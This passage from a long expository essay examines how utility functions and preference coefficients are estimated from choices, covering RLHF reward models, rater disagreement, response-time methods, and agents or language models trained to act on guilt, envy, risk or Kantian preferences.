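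Enke and Graeber also deny that researchers have proposed low confidence as a general test for mistakes, since people can be confident and wrong. They point out that economists don't agree on whether either pattern is a mistake. Without an agreed answer, the conflict between the methods shows that they can't all be right, but not which of them is wrong. The earlier proof about goals and errors implies that choices alone could not supply that answer.

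Whether Ana counts as cautious could depend on the method. An analyst who relied on riskless comparisons would tend to discard her refusals of small gambles and report a lower r, while one who relied on confidence would be more likely to discard the gambles she accepted and report a higher r.

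## Ratings used to train language models

Developers of language models also fit a utility function to people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Another common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model but makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

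### From comparisons to a score

That assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is the logit rule with λ absorbed into the scores. The log odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal A's score minus B's. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, the fitted scores differ by about 1.

Since only differences between scores matter, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that the scores need an extra constraint, such as summing to zero, and that identification also depends on which items people compared. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt can be shifted by a different constant and still fit the raters' choices equally well. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for tax advice therefore doesn't show that the poem is the better answer.

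As before, the scale of the scores depends on how carefully raters choose as well as on their tastes. Raters with the same tastes who chose twice as carefully would prefer A 88% of the time, and the gap in scores would rise from 1 to 2. The size of the gap can affect the trained model, because developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for departing from the original model. With a penalty weight of 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the original model's odds of giving A instead of B by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. A developer can offset this difference by raising the penalty weight, but not if raters are careful with short answers and careless with long ones.

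A model could give each rater a separate precision. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes such a model but doesn't settle when sparse and conflicting comparisons would identify what developers want to learn. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) doesn't treat its fitted scale as a measure of raters' noise, because raters may also disagree when a task is vague or their tastes differ.

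### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Researchers first used this method on short clips of behaviour, such as a simulated robot moving. They assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose a van loses a point for every step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another, two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

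Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge regret instead, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When moves have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where V is the most that the van can still earn from a given place. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them.

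If raters judge clips by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible clip provably identify the reward function well enough to determine which plans are best. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so those clips rank highest. Any reward function that reproduces the comparisons must rank the same clips highest. Since these clips show which actions are optimal in every situation, the fitted and true reward functions have the same best plans. The proof assumes that raters can recognise an optimal action, which is a strong assumption for hard tasks.

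If raters judge summed reward, the comparisons can fail to identify the best plans in three ways:

- Raters who make no mistakes reveal only an order. They prefer winning a gamble to a safe payoff of 0, and that to losing 10, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But an even gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10.
- Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. The van would then gain a point per step, and its best plan would be never to arrive.
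- If each clip has only one step, as when raters judge single answers from a language model, the comparisons reveal nothing about the discount factor.

Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or summed reward better describes people's choices. They taught participants the rules and payoffs of a delivery game, asked them to compare clips, and analysed 1,812 comparisons by 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Ignoring ties, these errors are roughly equivalent to giving the clip the person chose a probability of 57%, 54% and 50% respectively. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. With enough data, both led to nearly optimal driving, though Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model.

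A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what a developer learns by assuming that raters judge summed reward when they actually judge regret. The fitted "reward" is then an estimate of the advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. For example, a chatbot's clarifying question may be of little use in itself, but if asking it is the best move, its advantage is zero, the highest possible value.

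The mix-up is harmless for single answers, because the developer runs the same program under either interpretation and picks the answer with the highest score. The developers of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 treated each answer as a separate task. The mix-up could matter if a developer added up the scores over a conversation. If the best reply at each turn scored exactly zero, the sum would still favour the right replies, but the comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every score. A positive constant would reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation. Knox and colleagues found this kind of bias towards or against ending a task in simulations of simple grid tasks. The bias correctly predicted which of two methods did better in 73 of the 75 runs where their performance differed.

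### Raters who want different things

So far we have assumed that all raters have the same tastes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when judgements depend on hidden context, their term for factors missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions.

Suppose that, measured in a common unit, answer A is worth 1 more than answer B to 60% of raters, and B is worth 10 more than A to the other 40%. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons and scores 0.41 higher, so training favours A.

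If raters make mistakes, the result may be reversed. With λ = 1, the majority choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always choose B. A therefore wins 44% of the comparisons and scores 0.25 lower than B. Once λ exceeds about 1.6, A scores higher again. The raters' preferences are the same in each case, but the result depends less on how strongly they feel when they make fewer mistakes.

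The example can be extended with a third answer, C. The majority rank the answers A, B, C and the minority rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and each pair comes up equally often.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores always follow the order of these averages, which voting theorists call Borda counts. The reward model therefore ranks the answers B, A, C, an order no rater holds. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, though 60% of raters prefer A.

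The scores also depend on which answers the developer compares, since B overtook A only because C was added to the list. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by estimating how much different American political groups liked each option in 1,519 survey questions. In 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and in 136 it changed the winner.

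When raters are pooled, the fitted order still matches the order of average utility if differences between raters affect every answer in the same random way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone. If everybody slightly preferred A and chose it 60% of the time, the data would be the same as in the first example.

Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. It requires a common unit for different people's feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine people's interests as a social and political question.

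Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on both halves.

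Their remedy was to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judge the answer by the low end. The better of two versions reduced the 25% to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. The method has to assume that the scores of two answers vary independently, and its ranges partly depend on this assumption.

### What one comparison per rater leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what can and can't be inferred from a 60–40 split among raters. The table shows three groups that produce the same split when every rater has to choose and those with no preference toss a coin.

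| Group | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% always pick A, 30% always pick B, 20% have no preference | 48% | 10% | 20% |

A developer who collects one forced choice from each anonymous rater sees only the first column of figures. Yet averaging away the disagreement is reasonable in the first group, where it is noise, but in the second group the developer might offer each camp a different answer.

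Asking the same rater twice separates the first group from the second. If we code A as +1 and B as −1, the difference between the first two columns is half the variance in raters' average answers, which measures lasting disagreement. Allowing raters to answer "no preference" reveals the last column. Saravanan and colleagues prove that determining all three quantities requires both additions, and confirm this with simulated data.

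Their proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's lasting tastes. As in any retest, memory can break this assumption, and if a rater is tired both times, the effects of tiredness will look like a lasting taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual datasets record only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so researchers can't easily tell a change in the rater's state from ordinary noise.

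Some evidence suggests that ratings are unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that typical raters, not just a careless few, treated similar prompts inconsistently. But some of these differences could be reasonable, because the prompts weren't identical.

Another option is to ask each rater to rank three answers. Suppose half the raters rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as if everyone chose at random. But B never comes first in the full rankings, whereas random rankings would put it first a third of the time. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argued for collecting three-way comparisons because two-way choices can mix the preferences of different groups so that they can't be separated.

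Assumptions can partly replace richer data. If there are exactly two types of rater and each follows a Bradley–Terry model, comparing five answers in pairs gives ten percentages from which to determine nine unknowns. Having more percentages than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and the review of Bradley–Terry models cites a proof by Zhao and Xia (2019) that such mixtures are not always identifiable. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) therefore considers a weaker requirement, under which identification may fail for a negligible set of parameter values.

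### Recovering how strongly raters feel

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices can't reveal which answer has the higher average utility, even with only two answers and two types of rater. They also find that two labels from the same person are enough for an approximate correction, because they show how much preferences vary between people.

The average utility difference can be calculated exactly if every type of rater labels each comparison. Suppose a panel has three people from the majority and two from the minority in the first example, and let λ = 1. When all five agree, the log odds that they chose A rather than B equal the sum of their utility differences, 3 × 1 − 2 × 10 = −17. Dividing by five gives the average, −3.4. But the panel agrees on B only about 2% of the time, and on A less than once in a billion comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than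 three types, any method that trains the language model directly on such labels must discard every disagreement to get the right answer.

One suggestion is to fit a separate reward model for each type of rater and average the scores. This uses all the labels but requires training and storing several models. It also brings back the problem of scale, since a group that chooses twice as carefully counts twice as much in the average unless the developer can measure that carefulness, λ, some other way.

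Response times might provide the missing information without identifying anyone. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that raters accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences produce faster choices. In the first example with λ = 1, the minority would decide four to five times as fast as the majority. Echenique and colleagues give fast choices more weight and prove that their estimate approaches the true average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

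Response times also help to measure strong preferences. If a rater picks A 99.9% of the time, it takes a huge number of choices to tell that preference from a slightly stronger one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show that with simple reward functions, errors grow exponentially with the size of the rewards when the data contain only choices, but much more slowly when the data include response times. They tested their method on preferences between images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that reward models can't adapt to every possible rater from a few examples of choices alone, but can if the examples also include response times.

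Whether this works depends on why raters answer quickly. Echenique and colleagues assume that every rater has the same threshold, and so the same λ. If the minority in the example were just hasty, the method would overestimate how strongly they felt. Raters of language model answers also spend much of their time reading, and longer answers take longer to read however good they are. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but they tested the method on simulations and on choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. The standard datasets for language models don't record response times, so nobody can yet check the method on them.

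### Teaching raters to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make the raters fit the model rather than the reverse. They used the delivery game again and aimed to move people's answers towards those predicted by either summed reward or regret.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved answers towards summed reward? | Moved answers towards regret? |
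|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | Not detectably |

In the last row, the question "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by summed reward. In a version of the game with random events, a new wording meant to encourage one way of judging led to a significant increase only in a different one.

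These changes usually led to better learned reward functions, but closer conformity to a preference model didn't guarantee improvement. People trained to judge by summed reward followed that model more closely, yet the reward function fitted to their answers performed worse than the one fitted to untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems of summed reward. The raters had learned to give answers that left out some of the information the developer needed.

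Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't really test this, because they told participants what everything in the game was worth before asking for any comparisons. They showed that people can learn to translate a known goal into the answers a preference model predicts. A rater who judges a chatbot's answers isn't told what anything is worth, and may work out what matters while comparing them. Training that rater to look for immediate benefits could easily change what they value in an answer.

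On the behavioural reading of preference, training raters changes their preferences by definition, because it changes their pattern of choices. On the mental reading, training may improve the measurement, but only if the raters' aims stay the same. Either way, a good fit after training is not evidence that the model describes how people naturally judge. A better test would first measure separately what raters want from a chatbot, such as by recording which answers they go on to use, and then check whether training brings their ratings closer to that measure.

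## Agents trained on human utility functions

A designer can start with a coefficient and train an artificial agent to act on it, instead of estimating the coefficient from choices. One way is to put the coefficient into the reward, so that an agent loses some reward whenever it is ahead of the others. Another is to use a utility function to work out the right choice in many example problems, then train a model to give those answers.

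Suppose the designer wants an agent with Ana's guilt coefficient of 0.6. At a minimum, the agent should match her choices on menus like those used in training, such as taking (5, 5) over (8, 2). It should also adjust when the payoffs change. If the equal split falls to 4 dollars each, the agent should take (8, 2), which is worth 4.4. An agent that had only learned to pick equal numbers would get this wrong. The most demanding test is whether the agent still acts on the same coefficient in a new domain, such as negotiating Ana's rent.

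### Inequality as a cost in the reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt terms to the rewards of agents that learn by trial and error. Five agents moved around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each. Since two agents rarely pick an apple at the same moment, the reward on a single step says little about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals. With N agents, agent i received

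$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

where r is the reward on this step and e is the running total, which fades a little on every step before the new reward is added.

In the Cleanup game, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Ordinary agents stayed in the orchard and failed to keep the water clean. In groups where every agent had the guilt term, two of the five regularly cleaned the water, and the group collected far more apples. The envy term didn't help in this game.

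In the Harvest game, apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Guilt helped only slightly here, but envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in five had the envy term. That agent discouraged the others from overharvesting by using a beam that took 1 point from itself and fined its target 50. The fines also cancelled much of the group's gain.

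Both terms seem to work mainly by giving agents early feedback about overharvesting. Overharvesting brings immediate reward but does its damage much later, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting the damage to its cause. An inequality penalty arrives almost immediately, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared. The coefficients therefore partly compensate for a weakness of the learning algorithm, which they don't do in a model of a person dividing 10 dollars.

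The coefficients didn't come from people either. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the ordinary Fehr–Schmidt model, somebody with these coefficients would pay up to 83 cents to destroy a richer person's dollar, but only up to 5 cents to give a poorer person a dollar. The average human estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis imply 32 and 49 cents.

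But the running totals make even this comparison unreliable. Suppose 95% of each total carries over to the next step. A lead of one apple then reduces the agent's utility by β on the first step, 0.95β on the next, and so on, for a total of 20β. If β = 0.05, the total reduction equals the value of one apple. In a single division of money, β would have to be 1 for a one-dollar lead to reduce utility by the value of one dollar. Comparing these coefficients with human ones therefore requires knowing how fast the totals decay.

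A designer can also include the social term without changing the reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) points out that many algorithms multiply each update by a number that reflects how much better an action turned out than expected, and that this number can include the social term. Inspecting such an agent's reward function would not reveal the social term's coefficient.

### The same preference with opposite behaviour

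McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used an idea from social psychology called Social Value Orientation. They represented the split between an agent's reward and the average reward of the others as an angle. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° everybody gets the same, and at 90° the others get everything. Each agent had a target angle and lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

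$$u = r - w\,|\theta_{target} - \theta_{observed}|$$

For each game, McKee and colleagues set the weight w to the value that gave populations of altruists the highest total reward. In the varied populations, they drew each agent's target angle at random around an average. They chose evenly spaced averages from 15° to 75° rather than basing them on measurements of people. Each population had 30 agents, who played in changing groups of five. In the table, equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

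| Target angles in the population | Total reward, HarvestPatch | Equality | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations learn better all-round behaviour. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they trained no uniform population at 75°, where the diverse populations did best. The only average angle that both kinds of population share is 45°, where the differences are small. The advantage may come largely from the angle rather than from diversity.

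In the populations of pure altruists, most agents worked for the benefit of others, but a few specialised in collecting apples because someone had to receive them. All 30 agents had the same target. An analyst who watched them without knowing this would probably sort them into altruists and egoists, as a mixture model does with people.

The agents' observed angles also differed from their target angles. In the one population per game that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents tended to end up with more selfish splits than their targets. Some shortfall is expected, since the agents were also collecting apples for themselves. Each additional degree in the target angle was associated with an increase in the observed angle of about 1.5 degrees in HarvestPatch and 2.1 degrees in Cleanup.

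### Learning a utility function from examples

Training a model on choices computed from a utility function works well when the test resembles the training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision, such as choosing between two flats. Each character had five random weights, for attributes such as ceiling height and natural light. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices per character without stating the weights. The weights they then estimated from the models' choices between new pairs of options correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes similar training of six open models on choices between gambles.

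Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, went further and trained the probabilities of a model's choices. They valued an investment at μ − b(μ² + σ²), where μ is its average return and σ its standard deviation, both in percentage points, and b measures dislike of risk. They trained one copy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B with b = 0.0001 and a more cautious copy with b = 0.0045. If one investment has an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10 and another has an average return of 12% with a standard deviation of 40, the cautious copy should choose the first and the other copy the second.

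On menus left out of training, Buchanan and Foster recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. By their own standard errors, both targets are about four standard errors from these estimates, although they write that the targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. The differences are still small in practical terms. A bigger concern is that the results may depend on wording. Before training, three phrasings of the same question gave values of b of 0.0091, 0.0058 and 0.00015 for this model. Buchanan and Foster report such rewording tests only for the untrained models, so we don't know how much a new phrasing would change the trained values.

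### A selfish GPT-4o and a Kantian one

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of whether a trained utility function carries over to new problems. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-4o. One followed *homo economicus*, who cares only about their own payoff. The other followed *homo moralis* with a Kantian weight κ of 0.5, so it weighed its own payoff equally with the payoff it would get if both players acted as it did. The envy and guilt parameters were zero for both. Lu and colleagues call the copies rational and moral, but "selfish" and "Kantian" describe the utility functions better.

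Each copy learned from 400 examples of one game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In a typical example, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 34. The examples based the opponent's behaviour on the average guesses of people in an earlier experiment, who expected 28% of others to return cooperation and 11% to cooperate after a defection. A selfish player who moves first expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting, so they should cooperate. A selfish player who moves second should always defect.

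A Kantian player should also return cooperation. This lowers its score by about 1.5 points on average against the assumed opponents, but if both players did it, each would average 81 points instead of 62. Every example spelled out such a calculation before the answer, so the models were trained on the reasoning as well as the choice.

Lu and colleagues then had the trained copies play 18 games of three kinds and estimated the coefficients from their choices. The table includes the estimates for people who had played the same games. (Lu and colleagues report the inverse of λ.)

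| | Envy α | Guilt β | Kantian weight κ | Precision λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Selfish copy (target 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kantian copy (target 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The Kantian copy's κ came close to its target, but its guilt coefficient stayed far too high. The selfish copy's guilt coefficient fell a long way and stopped at about the human average, while its κ moved in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to identify when a player expects others to act as it does, because the Kantian term then hardly differs from ordinary self-interest. This fits the Kantian copy, which nearly always cooperated and gave others about a 90% chance of cooperating. It doesn't fit the selfish copy well, because in the prisoner's dilemmas that copy always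 cooperated first and never returned cooperation, but gave others about a 50% chance of cooperating first and about the same chance of returning cooperation.

The individual choices are more informative than the coefficients. The selfish copy cooperated first in all six prisoner's dilemmas. A selfish player would do so in only one of them given the beliefs used in training, and in none given the probabilities that the copy itself stated. Lu and colleagues think the cause may be that they favoured training games in which a selfish player's answer differs from that of an altruist or somebody who dislikes inequality. In many of those games, the selfish answer is to cooperate first and then defect. Menus that separate utility functions are well suited to estimating a coefficient, but a model trained on them can learn the usual answer instead of the calculation.

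The Kantian copy did respond to one change in payoffs. In one of the six games, a lone defector gets 90 points and a lone cooperator gets 10. Their average of 50 is more than the 45 each player gets from mutual cooperation, so a Kantian should not return cooperation in that game. The copy returned it 32% of the time there and always in the other five games.

Neither copy did well in the two kinds of game that were missing from the training data. In the table, the percentages in brackets are what the formula implies for a player who makes no mistakes.

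| Decision | Before training | Selfish copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return trust at a cost of 30 points | 86% | 40% (0%) | 30% (0%) |
| Return trust at a cost of 40 points | 88% | 82% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Accept 15 points when refusing pays 10 | 54% | 0% (100%) | 2% (100%) |

In these two trust games, players average 50 points whether everyone keeps the money or everyone returns it, so even a Kantian would decide by self-interest. The model trained to be *homo economicus* gave up 40 points more often than it gave up 30, and it never chose 15 points over 10. The untrained model sometimes did choose the 15 points, so it was closer to *homo economicus* on that question.

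The results also depended on cues about the agent's identity. Without them, the selfish copy returned trust 9% of the time on average instead of 55%. Lu and colleagues describe the influence of these cues as limited, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Still, training changed the model's behaviour where a simple instruction had not, since GPT-4o kept returning cooperation every time when told to be self-interested.

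### Driverless cars

Lu and colleagues next gave the two copies dilemmas from a 2016 study of driverless cars by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. In the simplest, a car must either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Both copies always called swerving the moral choice, compared with about three quarters of people. The untrained model always did too, so the result can't be attributed to the training.

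A second set of questions asked how willing the agent would be to buy each of two cars, one that saves the most lives and one that protects its passengers at all costs. One version told the agent to imagine riding with a family member, and the other with a coworker. Answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Life-saving car, family | Life-saving car, coworker | Protective car, family | Protective car, coworker |
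|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 37 | 46 | 41 |
| GPT-4o before training | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Selfish copy | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Kantian copy | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the change in the selfish copy's answers between the family and coworker versions as a self-interested response to personal stakes. But the copy is in the car in both versions, and its utility function has no term for relatives. A selfish buyer who values their own life should want the protective car in both versions, and this copy hardly ever did. The spread of its answers about the life-saving car suggests nearly all were 0 or 100, perhaps because every answer in its training data was a string of zeros and ones.

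Lu and colleagues emphasise that the Kantian copy gave steady answers, but those answers were close to the untrained model's. More fundamentally, the formula takes points as its input, and nobody has said how many points a life is worth. Without that number, the formula makes no definite prediction about these questions, so no pattern of answers could show that the coefficient had carried over.

### Prices that moved more with the prompt

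Pricing is a better test because the payoffs are profits. Two sellers with costs of 1 per unit set prices over 300 rounds, and customers tend to prefer the cheaper product. Both sellers charge 1.47 if each maximises its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if they act as one monopolist. Lu and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself and ran each pairing three times under two prompts. One prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, and the other emphasised exploring and included a statement that undercutting a rival brings more sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

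| Pair | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Selfish copies | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Kantian copies | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

Changing the prompt moved prices by 0.20 to 0.31. Replacing the selfish copies with Kantian ones moved them by only 0.09 under the first prompt and 0.04 under the second. Training made prices less sensitive to the prompt, but a few words of instruction still affected them more than the utility function the sellers had learned. Three runs per pairing are too few to measure the smaller differences well.

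Lu and colleagues interpret the low prices of the Kantian copies as consistent with Kantian preferences, but I think their formula implies high prices. A Kantian seller considers what they would earn if both sellers charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. In a single round with κ = 0.5, two such sellers would charge about 1.71, well above the competitive price of 1.47. Low prices benefit customers, but the utility function doesn't include customers' payoffs. The Kantian copies may have learned a general idea of decent behaviour from the examples, or from the word "moral", instead of the calculation. If so, anyone who judged the agent by its label would mistake prices below 1.47 for a success.

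### Imitating people without a utility function

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) instead trained a language model on a large body of human behaviour from psychological experiments, so that it would predict what people do in many kinds of task. They did not choose a utility function for the model, and it has no explicit guilt coefficient.

Imitating people's choices avoids some of the problems in the previous sections. If people share money differently when they can also take it, an imitator can learn both patterns without a formula that covers them. But it also learns people's mistakes. A model that predicts the answers of Oprea's participants should overvalue a guaranteed $2.50, as many of them did, whereas an assistant that buys things for them should not. *Centaur* was built for prediction. Anyone who wanted to use such a model as an assistant would first have to separate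 people's errors from their preferences, and would lack the evidence to do so, just as other analysts do.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that *Centaur* proposes no mechanisms of thought and so models behaviour without cognition. The same method could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human produced, so a good fit is poor evidence about how people think. This objection is serious on the mental reading of preference but hardly matters on the behavioural one. An analyst could fit Fehr and Schmidt's formula to *Centaur*'s choices and get a β, but it would be another summary of choices, and it would reflect the model's prediction errors as well as people's own errors.

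### Choosing a coefficient and representing a person

A designer can give an agent any coefficient that makes it behave as intended and produces good results. Hughes and colleagues could therefore use an envy coefficient of 5 without showing that people have one. Because that number wasn't taken from humans, low test–retest reliability in humans doesn't count against using it.

A coefficient chosen in this way still needs a unit, which the designer can also choose. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores language models by how often they take the best action for an agent that values an amount x at 1 − e^(−0.01x), including in gambles over money, lives and hours of computer time. For such an agent, a 50% chance of 100 dollars is worth 38 dollars if x is in dollars, but only 69 cents if x is in cents.

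Claiming that an agent represents people requires more evidence than describing how the agent behaves. Hughes and colleagues say their results help to explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist. Their simulations show that guilt and envy terms can produce cooperation among agents that learn in a certain way. To show that human cooperation arises this way, they would need coefficients estimated from people facing similar problems, with realistic sizes and comparable units.

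Buchanan and Foster's method raises the same issue for a single person. They show how an investor could have a model trained to use a chosen value of b. If the investor picks b after seeing what it implies for their savings, they have made a decision that they can change. If an adviser estimates b from the investor's choices between lotteries, every doubt about that estimate also applies to the model. Accurate training doesn't remove these doubts, and it may hide them, because the model will apply even a wrong value consistently.

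Suppose a designer copies Ana's β of 0.6 into the apple-collecting agents. If the running totals carry over 95% from step to step, each apple of lead reduces an agent's total reward by 20 × 0.6 = 12 apples. An agent that was already ahead would leave apples on the tree to avoid a bigger lead. Ana wouldn't do this, since at β = 0.6 she would rather have an extra dollar than not, even when she is ahead, so the copied number no longer describes her. Dividing it by 20 would fix the units, but the estimate would still come from choices about sharing money with a stranger.

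Whether a trained agent *has* the preference is a separate question. Lu and colleagues treat the coefficients they estimate for GPT-4o as pseudo-true values, meaning the values that best summarise its choices within a formula that may be wrong, and give them no psychological meaning. Plunkett and colleagues offer some evidence beyond choices. When they asked their trained models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from the models' choices, although the models had never been shown those weights. For the untrained models, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training on choices therefore also changed the models' reports about themselves, as we would expect if the weights were more than a pattern in the choices. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection.

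Even a perfectly accurate report from a model of its own weights would describe only the model. To find out whether an agent represents Ana, a designer would have to give both of them decisions that were not used in the estimate or the training, such as real choices about her pension, and check whether Ana, after thinking them over, would choose as the agent did.

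## Estimating the preferences of instructed language models

An experimenter can come close to setting a language model's preferences by writing them into the prompt, without any fine-tuning, and can then check whether an experiment recovers them. Nobody can do this with a person, for example by giving Ana a guilt coefficient of 0.6. In an early example, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models told to value efficiency, equality or their own payoff mostly chose accordingly when they divided money. The experimenter can also ask the same question thousands of times, each in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

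If an estimate misses its target, the model may not have followed the instruction, the analyst may have fitted the wrong formula, or the instruction's wording may not have specified a number.

### Twenty-four instructions

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave 24 different instructions to three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). They assumed this utility function:

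$$U = \frac{\theta_m M + \theta_{env}E - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|}{10}, \qquad M = (1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y$$

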